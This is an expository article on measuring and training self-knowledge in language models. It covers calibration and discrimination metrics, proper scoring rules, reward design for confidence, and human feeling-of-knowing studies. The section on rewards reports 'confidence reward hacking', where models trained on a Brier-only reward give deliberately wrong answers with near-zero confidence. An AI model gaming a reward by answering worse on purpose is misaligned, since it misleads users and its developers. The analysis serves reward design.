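# Training a model to be right and training it to know when it is right

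## How accuracy and self-knowledge are defined and measured

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as knowing what one knows, sensing that an answer may be wrong, or deciding to check it. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Measuring metacognition requires separating first-order accuracy, which is how often a system's answers are right, from metacognitive access, which is the system's ability to tell, from its own state, how likely its answer is to be right. A student who scores 60% on an exam and can mark which answers were guesses has lower first-order accuracy but more metacognitive access than a classmate who scores 80% and is equally confident in every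 answer.

Developers put a lot of effort into training language models to answer correctly. It is less clear whether this training also teaches a model to tell when it is right, whether that ability needs separate training, or whether training for accuracy harms it. This matters in practice because a user who cannot check an answer has little to go on except the model's confidence.

The usual picture of the relation comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name. The meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information about how the search is going. In control, it sends information back to start, continue or stop the search. Monitoring and control are logically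 independent. Nelson and Narens give the example of a time traveller who can watch history but not affect it, and so has monitoring without control.

Monitoring can happen before or after a person answers. A feeling of knowing is a person's prediction that they would recognize an answer they cannot now recall, while a confidence judgment concerns an answer they have already given. In both cases the experimenter has only the person's report. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and study where their reports are distorted instead of trusting them, much as an optician studies a telescope. The same caution applies to a model that outputs "90% sure".

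This scheme can be used without assuming that a language model contains two separate levels. To count a model as monitoring itself, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, requires only that some internal signal separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This definition is deliberately minimal, but it is useful because a model can fail to meet it. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that many papers use "metacognition" more loosely, for almost any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

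Monitoring is also harder to observe than control. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), also by Cacioli, a model answers a question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Some models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that could not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones would behave the same way. Telling these cases apart requires a graded measure of confidence.

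### Where a model's confidence comes from

There are three common ways to get such a measure from a language model's output.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers, usually because the prompt asks for a figure between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100) after the answer. Researchers can collect it without access to the model's workings, so it is the natural choice for commercial systems. It is also coarse. Cacioli cites an experiment in which more than 78% of the figures on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

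Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter it picks. For a longer answer, researchers commonly average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average logarithm is about −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. The score is finely graded, but it depends on wording as well as fact. Even when the model strongly favors one date, it may split its probability between two ways of writing that date, which lowers the score. Cacioli therefore calls the score a measure of fluency.

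Output consistency is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option when it answers the same question many times. If 18 of 20 attempts name Sydney as the capital of Australia, consistency is 0.9 even though the answer is wrong, so firm misconceptions score as high as knowledge.

A correctness probe is a small classifier or regression that an experimenter trains on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The experimenter has the model answer thousands of questions, records the activations for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the probe to predict the mark. If the probe also predicts well on questions left out of the fitting, the activations carry information about correctness. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, since the probe was fitted with an answer key that the model doesn't have when it answers. In Nelson and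 Narens's terms, a successful probe shows that there is something to monitor, but leaves open whether anything in the model monitors it.

These signals can differ for the same answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) states that verbalized confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. A result about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind was measured.

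### Calibration and discrimination

If each answer in a set has a stated confidence and is marked right or wrong, two separate properties can be measured. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low confidence is overall.

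The usual measure of calibration for language models is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

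The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a tool from the study of signal detection. To draw the curve, one picks a confidence cut-off and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for other cut-offs. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

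The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it can be split algebraically into separate parts for each.

These measures can diverge widely. For example, two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. System A states 70% confidence every time. System B states 95% confidence on 70 questions and gets 65 of them right. It states 80% on the other 30 and gets 5 right.

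System A has a single bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its calibration error is 0. All its answers have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. System B has two bins. In the upper bin, 92.9% of answers are right against a stated confidence of 95%, a gap of 2.1 points. In the lower bin, 16.7% are right against a stated confidence of 80%, a gap of 63.3 points. Weighting these gaps by 0.7 and 0.3 gives a calibration error of about 0.21. System B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,625 pairs, the two tie in 450, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 25. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,625 + 225) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.88.

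| | Share right | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| System B | 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.209 |
| System B, relabelled | 70% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.088 |

A buyer who looked only at calibration error would choose System A, whose confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. This weakness is well known, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system can bring its calibration error close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score is hardly more useful here, because System B's gain from discrimination and its loss from bad calibration happen to cancel out.

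The last row of the table is the most important. Changing only System B's confidence labels, from 95% to 93% and from 80% to 17%, reduces its calibration error to zero and its Brier score by more than half. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed. Relabelling cannot help System A in this way, because it gives every answer the same label, and a new label would still cover right and wrong answers alike. A table of corrections can therefore sometimes repair bad calibration afterwards, but it cannot repair missing discrimination, because the labels lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

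Writers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* holds that confidence figures users can take at face value are more useful in deployment than a ranking alone. Cacioli, with an example much like the one above, argues that calibration error favours the wrong model. Both positions have merit, depending on how the user uses the figures. Someone checking the ten most doubtful answers out of a hundred needs only the ranking, while someone weighing a 5% risk against a 20% risk needs the figures to be accurate. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of a system that states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but a user who took the 99% literally would be badly misled.

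Discrimination is a better guide than calibration to whether a system knows when it is right. It is also better suited to token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that calibration error treats a score as the probability of being correct, which a token score need not be, while AUROC, a measure of discrimination, uses only the order of the scores.

### Why accuracy gets in the way

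AUROC is also flawed, because it depends on how good the system is at the task. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains why with an example in which each question has two options and the system picks at random when it has no idea. Half of those guesses will be right. Even a system that judged its own states perfectly couldn't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, because nothing inside it distinguishes them. So the more the system guesses, the lower its AUROC falls, even though its self-knowledge is no worse.

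Psychologists deal with this by way of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of thing apart. Take one of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean gave to language models: decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The hit rate is the share of damaged sentences that the model calls damaged. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls damaged. The theory supposes that each sentence produces a quantity of internal evidence, which varies from sentence to sentence in a bell curve; the curve for damaged sentences sits higher than the curve for intact ones, and the model answers "damaged" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

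d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2. A model that gives the positive answer more readily, with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%, also has a d′ of 2, although it gets fewer sentences right overall. d′ is useful because it measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer.

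An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and would be more confident the further that evidence lay from the threshold. Together, d′ and the threshold therefore limit how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the confidence ratings a model actually gave. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the ratio meta-d′/d′ metacognitive efficiency. It measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to what the system's accuracy on the task would allow. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence behind the answers has been lost by the time of the confidence rating. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but the ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence rating draws on information that the answer didn't, for instance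 because the system kept thinking after it had answered.

The ceiling is easy to underrate. An ideal observer with bell curves of equal width and no bias toward either answer has the following AUROC:

| d′ | Share right | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers have perfect self-knowledge, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the third had far more of it than the first.

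Real data support this. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing experiments with people. Three of these experiments, with 970 participants in total, varied the difficulty of the task. Going from the hardest to the easiest questions raised AUROC by more than two standard deviations on average, and raw meta-d′ by about as much, but lowered the ratio by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, on three language models and three two-choice tasks, AUROC closely tracked d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), and in one comparison AUROC and the ratio ranked two models in opposite orders.

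The ratio is also imperfect. Using a public collection of confidence experiments, Guggenmos found that it declines a little as d′ rises. Rahnev found the same slight overcorrection but still recommends the ratio as a default. Where possible, it is safer to avoid needing a correction, either by choosing questions on which both systems are equally accurate or by comparing two confidence signals on the same answers.

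### Open-ended questions

The ratio can't be computed directly for most questions that people ask a language model, because they don't have two options. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no signal-present and signal-absent version, so there is no hit rate, no false-alarm rate and no d′ to divide by. Some researchers have applied the ratio anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two cases and the confidence level as the response. Cacioli, who did this in an earlier version of his own paper and then withdrew it, explains that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is near 1 for any model. The small departures from 1 that remained in his data followed the shape of the confidence distributions almost exactly and did not measure efficiency.

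His replacement comes from information theory. It measures how much seeing a system's confidence reduces an outsider's uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of the original uncertainty. System A above scores 0. System B scores about 0.48, so its confidence removes roughly half of the uncertainty. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar quantity. His measure works for any kind of question, and it accounts for how little uncertainty there is to remove when a system is nearly always right. But it involves no ideal observer, so it cannot show how much of the attainable self-knowledge a system has.

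Guessing also affects scores differently in the two formats. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, while a blind guess at a novelist's name is almost always wrong and so is easy to flag. If a system answers two-choice questions with 70% accuracy and bases its confidence only on the evidence behind its answers, its AUROC can't exceed about 0.67. System B's AUROC of 0.88 would be impossible under those conditions but may be unremarkable on open questions, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

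Open answers also raise the more basic problem of deciding which are right, and mistakes in marking them affect any measure of discrimination. Cacioli's first automatic marker missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to find a correct name inside a longer sentence. Correcting the marks changed the order of the models.

### Three different claims

The claim that accuracy and self-knowledge are "separate" may mean that the two abilities are measurably different, that a developer can train them separately, or that training one does not harm the other. People easily confuse these meanings, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

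Measurable difference is the weakest, since it requires only that systems of equal accuracy differ in discrimination, as A and B do. Comparing finished models in this way cannot show what training would do. A child's height and shoe size can be measured separately, but a growth spurt increases both. Cacioli therefore moves too quickly from the premise that answering and monitoring are different problems to the conclusion that a model good at the first and poor at the second needs recalibration and not retraining. And if the poor monitoring is poor discrimination, recalibration in the ordinary sense will not fix it, for the same reason that relabelling cannot fix System A.

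To show that the abilities can be trained separately, researchers must either train a model's confidence and find that discrimination improves while the answers stay the same, or train the answers and find that efficiency does not change. A correctness probe easily passes the first test because fitting it leaves the model and its answers unchanged, but it arguably improves the experimenter's access to the model rather than the model's access to itself.

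Training for confidence might leave accuracy unchanged even if training for accuracy makes confidence less reliable, so harmlessness has to be checked in both directions. The result can also depend on the measure. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on a two-choice task from 69% to 84% while its AUROC stays at 0.66. The AUROC ceiling rises with accuracy, here from 0.66 to 0.80, so the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.5. The model answers from better evidence, but its confidence reflects none of the improvement. Suppose instead that training makes the model state higher confidence on every answer without changing how it ranks them. Calibration gets worse but discrimination doesn't, and a table of corrections would fix the stated confidence.

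## What scoring rules and gradients imply

Calculation alone is enough to answer some of these questions. It shows what a model that maximized a given score or reward would do, but not whether training would produce such a model. Published claims of a conflict between accuracy and calibration mix these two issues. Some of the conflicts are in the optimum, meaning the behaviour that earns the most reward, and others are in the steps that training takes towards it.

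### Three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score splits exactly into three parts. The split comes from weather forecasting, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits it to Murphy (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and perfect calibration gives zero. Resolution is the variance of the share right across confidence levels. It is zero if that share is the same at every level, so that answers given at 90% are right no more often than answers given at 50%. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes themselves. If a share *a* of the answers are right, it equals *a*(1 − *a*), so it depends only on accuracy.

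For the two systems of the previous section, each right on 70 of 100 questions, the parts are:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| System B | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| System B, relabelled | 0 | 0.122 | 0.210 | 0.088 |

Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, but resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. A system that states 10% confidence in all its right answers and 90% in all its wrong ones has the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of 0. A user who knew the labels were backwards could still use them to separate every right answer from every wrong one.

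*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split from squared error to strictly proper scoring rules in general. A scoring rule for probability estimates is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

The uncertainty term of the Brier score is outside a weather forecaster's control, because a forecaster cannot change how often it rains. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes this term as the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. A language model can change the term, because it produces the answers whose correctness it predicts. The term is largest at 50% accuracy and falls towards both ends, so it is 0.0475 whether a model is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time. Below 50% accuracy, a model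 can therefore improve its Brier score by answering worse.

### Repairing calibration by relabelling

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration error as the part of the score that the best possible relabelling removes, and refinement error as the part that remains. For the Brier score, refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution.

The most common relabelling method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Berta and colleagues trace to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A classifier computes a number called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax is applied. The developer chooses the T that gives the best score on a set of marked answers kept out of training. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities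 closer together, which reduces overconfidence.

For a single confidence figure, temperature scaling divides the log odds by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81%, and 80% (4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1). The order of the figures does not change, so AUROC stays the same. The model's answers also stay the same, because dividing all the logits by one positive number cannot change which is the largest. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls this preservation of accuracy a defining characteristic of the method.

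A method that adjusts the probabilities of a whole list of options can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its first choice 52% on one question, with nearly all the rest on one other option, and 67% on another question, with 11% on each of three other options. At T = 2 the first figure becomes about 51% and the second about 45%, which reverses their order. A method is guaranteed to preserve discrimination only if it relabels the confidence figure itself.

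Temperature scaling never moves a confidence level across 50%, so it cannot turn System B's 80% into the correct 17%. Isotonic regression can, because it fits the best non-decreasing function of any shape. But it may map neighbouring confidence levels to the same value, which discards any difference between them.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) compared relabelling methods on seven image classifiers and shows how much such merging can reduce discrimination and accuracy. One of the methods, histogram binning, sorts probabilities into bins and gives everything in a bin the same label. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, one version of it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than nine-tenths. It also cut the discrimination part from 0.702 to 0.128 (in hundredths) and accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Accuracy fell because these classifiers pick the class with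 the highest probability, and binning scrambled the order of the probabilities. A smoothed isotonic regression lowered miscalibration less but left discrimination at 0.703 and accuracy at 77.3%.

Calibration is therefore easy to separate from accuracy. Anyone with a set of marked answers can repair it after training, although the repair holds only for questions like the ones in that set. Berta and colleagues observed that calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times in training, so their recipe stops training when refinement error is lowest and relabels the confidence scores afterwards. Relabelling cannot repair discrimination, as the example of System A shows.

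### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Discrimination has to come from training, if the model does not have it already. In reinforcement learning, a model samples responses and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose that each response contains an answer, with a chance *p* of being right, and a stated confidence *c*, and that the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign. The expected reward is

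−*p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is best when *c* = *p*, so the reward favors honest confidence. But the term before it, the uncertainty of a single answer, depends on which answer the model gives. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns −0.16. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, as much as a certain right answer. Any model can produce a wrong answer, for instance by writing gibberish, so on a hard question this reward is highest for giving up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The models they trained on the Brier score alone ended with almost no right answers.

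Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The expected score is now 2*pc* − *c*², where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *c* is the model's stated confidence. It is still highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*² and so rises with *p*. An honest model scores 0.36 on average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. A model that misstates its confidence also has no reason to choose a worse answer, because for any fixed *c* the expected score never falls as *p* rises.

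The same remedy fails for another proper score, the logarithmic score, which gives ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The expected rewards at honest confidence are:

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier plus one point | Log plus one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.02 | 0.0004 | −0.08 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
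| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

In the last column, an answer with a 2% chance of being correct gets a higher reward than one with a 50% chance. The reward falls until *p* is about 27%, then rises, and returns to zero only at about 65%. If the best answer a model can find has less than about a 65% chance of being correct, the model gets a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence near zero.

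### Which scoring rules are safe

Damani and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both cases. Let S(*c*, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence *c* and being right, and S(*c*, 0) the penalty for stating *c* and being wrong. The reward is λ points for a right answer, minus the penalty. The theorem has two parts:

1. For any answer, the best confidence to state is *p* if and only if S is a proper scoring rule.
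2. At honest confidence, an answer with a higher chance of being right always earns at least as much if and only if S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p* from 0 to 1.

The condition follows from a short derivation. The honest reward is W(*p*) = λ*p* − *p*S(*p*, 1) − (1 − *p*)S(*p*, 0). Raising *p* slightly also shifts the confidence that the model should state, but at the honest point a tiny shift in confidence makes no difference to the expected penalty. What remains is

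W′(*p*) = λ − [S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0)]

The last line of the printed proof drops λ and reverses the sign of the bracket, but the condition there is correct. The bracket is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at a given confidence. A model that assigns 2% confidence to an answer that turns out to be right has made a bad forecast, and the bonus for the right answer must outweigh the extra penalty. For the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 3.9 at 2% and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough at every confidence level.

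Damani and colleagues' summary of this, that the scoring rule must be bounded, is a little too simple, because the penalty's weight also matters and some unbounded penalties work. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty and keeps the one-point bonus, the honest reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues describe a reward of *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident errors is unbounded, but the rule still works because the penalty for being right at low confidence stays small. Their general condition is that the rule is proper and that, at a confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under a proper rule, rewards rise with confidence for right answers and fall for wrong ones, so every right answer then earns at least as much as any wrong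 one.

The result is easier to see in an equivalent description, which Tan and colleagues adapt from work by Kalai and colleagues on exam scoring. It uses a series of exams, each with its own threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected mark only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Stating a confidence of *c* is equivalent to answering in every exam with a threshold below *c* and leaving the rest blank. If the exam with threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the average mark is exactly the Brier reward plus one point for a right answer. A wrong answer never scores more than a right one in any of these exams, so it can't score more on average.

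The conflicts so far all lie in the optimum, and a developer can avoid every one of them by choosing a different reward.

### Do the gradients conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a conflict remains. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model samples answers and earns a reward when an automatic check finds them right. They compare two gradients. A gradient is the direction to change a model's parameters to improve an objective fastest. If two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves one objective harms the other.

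Take a single question. R is 1 if a sampled response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its average *r* is the model's accuracy on the question. Each response also carries a confidence φ between 0 and 1, whose average is *c*. The accuracy objective is *r*, and the calibration objective is minus a penalty on the mismatch between *c* and *r*. Ma and colleagues assume that the model is overconfident (*c* > *r*) and that its right responses tend to carry higher confidence, so that the covariance of R and φ is positive. They conclude that the two gradients oppose each other, by a measure of alignment that weighs parameter changes by their effect on the model's outputs. For a squared gap, (*c* − *r*)², their formula gives

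alignment = −2(*c* − *r*) Cov(R, φ)

which is negative. The reasoning is intuitive enough. An overconfident model should lower its confidence, its confident responses are more often right, and making those responses rarer costs accuracy.

The difficulty lies in one step. The calibration objective depends on both confidence and accuracy, but the proof differentiates it only through confidence. The longer version in the paper's appendix does the same. Ma and colleagues do not work out the missing term, but the calculation is short. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap for an overconfident model, and with that effect included the formula becomes

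alignment = 2(*c* − *r*) [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

The variance of R is *r*(1 − *r*). The covariance is *r*(1 − *r*) times the difference between average confidence on right responses and on wrong ones. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance. The alignment is therefore never negative for an overconfident model.

Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts at a question, with an average confidence of 95% when right and 70% when wrong. Its overall confidence is 80%, twice its accuracy. The variance of correctness is 0.24, and its covariance with confidence is 0.06. The formula in the paper gives −0.048, and the full derivative gives +0.144. When the model moves one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones, its accuracy rises by one point but its average confidence rises by a quarter of a point, so the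 gap shrinks.

Both formulas assume that the model can change the probability of each response independently, which a real network with shared parameters cannot do exactly. The result also depends on the penalty. If the expected Brier score replaces the squared gap, the penalty also contains the term *r*(1 − *r*), and the alignment can be negative. This is the familiar problem with rewarding the Brier score alone, and adding one point for a correct response fixes it. Every right response then receives at least as much reward as any wrong one, so by the same measure and under the same assumption, a step that raises the combined reward never lowers accuracy.

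The paper's formula does describe one real situation, in which the training algorithm treats measured accuracy as a fixed target. A calibration step is then rewarded only for lowering confidence, and it can do so by making good answers rarer. In that case, the conflict comes from the update rule rather than from the two aims. Ma and colleagues' remedy addresses this cause by rewarding the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration, so that a calibration reward never directly changes the probability of an answer.

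Tan and colleagues point out a separate problem with the calibration reward that Ma and colleagues use, which is that it is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's accuracy on the question. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question and cannot tell the good attempts from the bad. The target is 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Stating the median target minimizes the average absolute error, so the model earns the most reward by stating 80% confidence, although its accuracy is 60%. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover this reward.

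### Obstacles on the way to the optimum

A reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to learn from, for example when a model states its confidence by sampling a number as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sampling causes two problems. First, random variation in the stated number adds its full variance to the expected squared error. A model that outputs 60% half the time and 80% half the time, in the same situation, scores 0.01 worse than one that always outputs 70%. Second, sampling breaks the chain of derivatives between the parameters and the number, so the training algorithm gets only a score for each sampled number, not the direction in which to move it. No change to the reward fixes either problem. The paper's alternative is to reserve two tokens for confidence and read it from their relative probability, which the algorithm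 can adjust directly.

Training also does little to teach a model to use confidence figures that it almost never states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pressure to state a particular confidence more often is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it says 30% on one attempt in five, the pressure towards 30% is more than thirty times as strong as if it says so on one attempt in two hundred. Real models are closer to the second case. Before any training on confidence, each of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested gave a figure below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses.

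Adding one point for a correct answer to the Brier reward never rewards worse answers, but it gives little reward for progress on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, raising that chance from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while a reward for correctness alone would add 0.05. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 under the combined reward and still 0.05 under correctness alone. Some algorithms rescale rewards within each question, which offsets part of the difference, but Damani and colleagues turned off the part of the rescaling that would help.

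Tan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such obstacles matter. They designed a series of rewards that are all maximized by giving the best available answer with honest confidence, but that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Models trained with these rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. If training had reached the optimum, the choice of reward would have made no difference.

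One possible conflict is not an obstacle on the route and does not disappear with a better reward. Subtracting the three parts of the Brier score from accuracy gives the average value of Damani and colleagues' reward over a whole set of questions:

average reward = accuracy² + resolution − reliability

System B with corrected labels is right 70% of the time and gets a reward of 0.49 + 0.12, or 0.61. This is higher than the 0.56 for a model that is right 75% of the time and always says 75%, even though System B is less accurate. The theorem still holds, because it compares answers to a single question for a model that is free to choose the best one. A model with the second model's accuracy and System B's discrimination would beat both. But if limited capacity forces a model to trade accuracy for discrimination, getting the highest reward can require giving up some accuracy.

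The formula also shows that a proper scoring rule rewards resolution. A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones scores better when its stated confidence reflects the difference, but the rule does not give the model that ability. Damani and colleagues note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, so *p* can only mean the chance of being right given what the model can work out. If a model can work out nothing beyond its average accuracy, stating that average every time is already optimal.

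## Human experiments on knowing what one knows

A scoring rule can reward a model for knowing when it is right, but it does not give the model that knowledge. Experiments on human memory show where such knowledge can come from. Most of them study moments when people cannot recall a name but feel sure they know it.

### Recall, judge, recognize

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart published the first experiment on the feeling of knowing. People tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognize the answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on those questions, choosing, for example, among Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. They did better on the questions where they had predicted they would recognize the answer.

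Dozens of experiments have since used this procedure, with children, older adults and students, and with material from capital cities to nonsense syllables. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) report that these judgments are usually more accurate than chance but far from perfect. They attribute part of the imperfection to the multiple-choice test. With four options, someone who knows nothing still guesses right a quarter of the time, and someone who can rule out three options gets the answer without recognizing it. So they tried two tests that have no wrong options.

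One test measured how easily people could read the answer to a question they had missed. Each of 32 students answered questions until they had missed 21, then ranked the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answer. For nine of these questions, a projector flashed the correct answer for about 27 milliseconds and then covered it with jumbled letters. Each further flash lasted about 4 milliseconds longer than the one before, until the student read the word or ten flashes had passed. The students answered another nine of the questions in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

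The other test measured relearning. After missing 12 questions, students ranked them in the same way. A group of 44 then saw each question for five seconds and its answer for one second, and counted backwards by threes for 30 seconds before the next question. At the end, they tried to recall all 12 answers. A second group of 43 took the multiple-choice test instead.

Nelson and colleagues measured the accuracy of feelings of knowing with the gamma correlation, which uses every pair of questions that differ in both feeling of knowing and test result. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the stronger feeling goes with the better result, minus the share in which it goes with the worse one. On a test marked right or wrong, gamma is AUROC with ties left out, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with chance at 0.

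| Test | Gamma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, first experiment | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Reading the flashed answer in fewer flashes | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Multiple choice, second experiment | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Relearning | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.48 |

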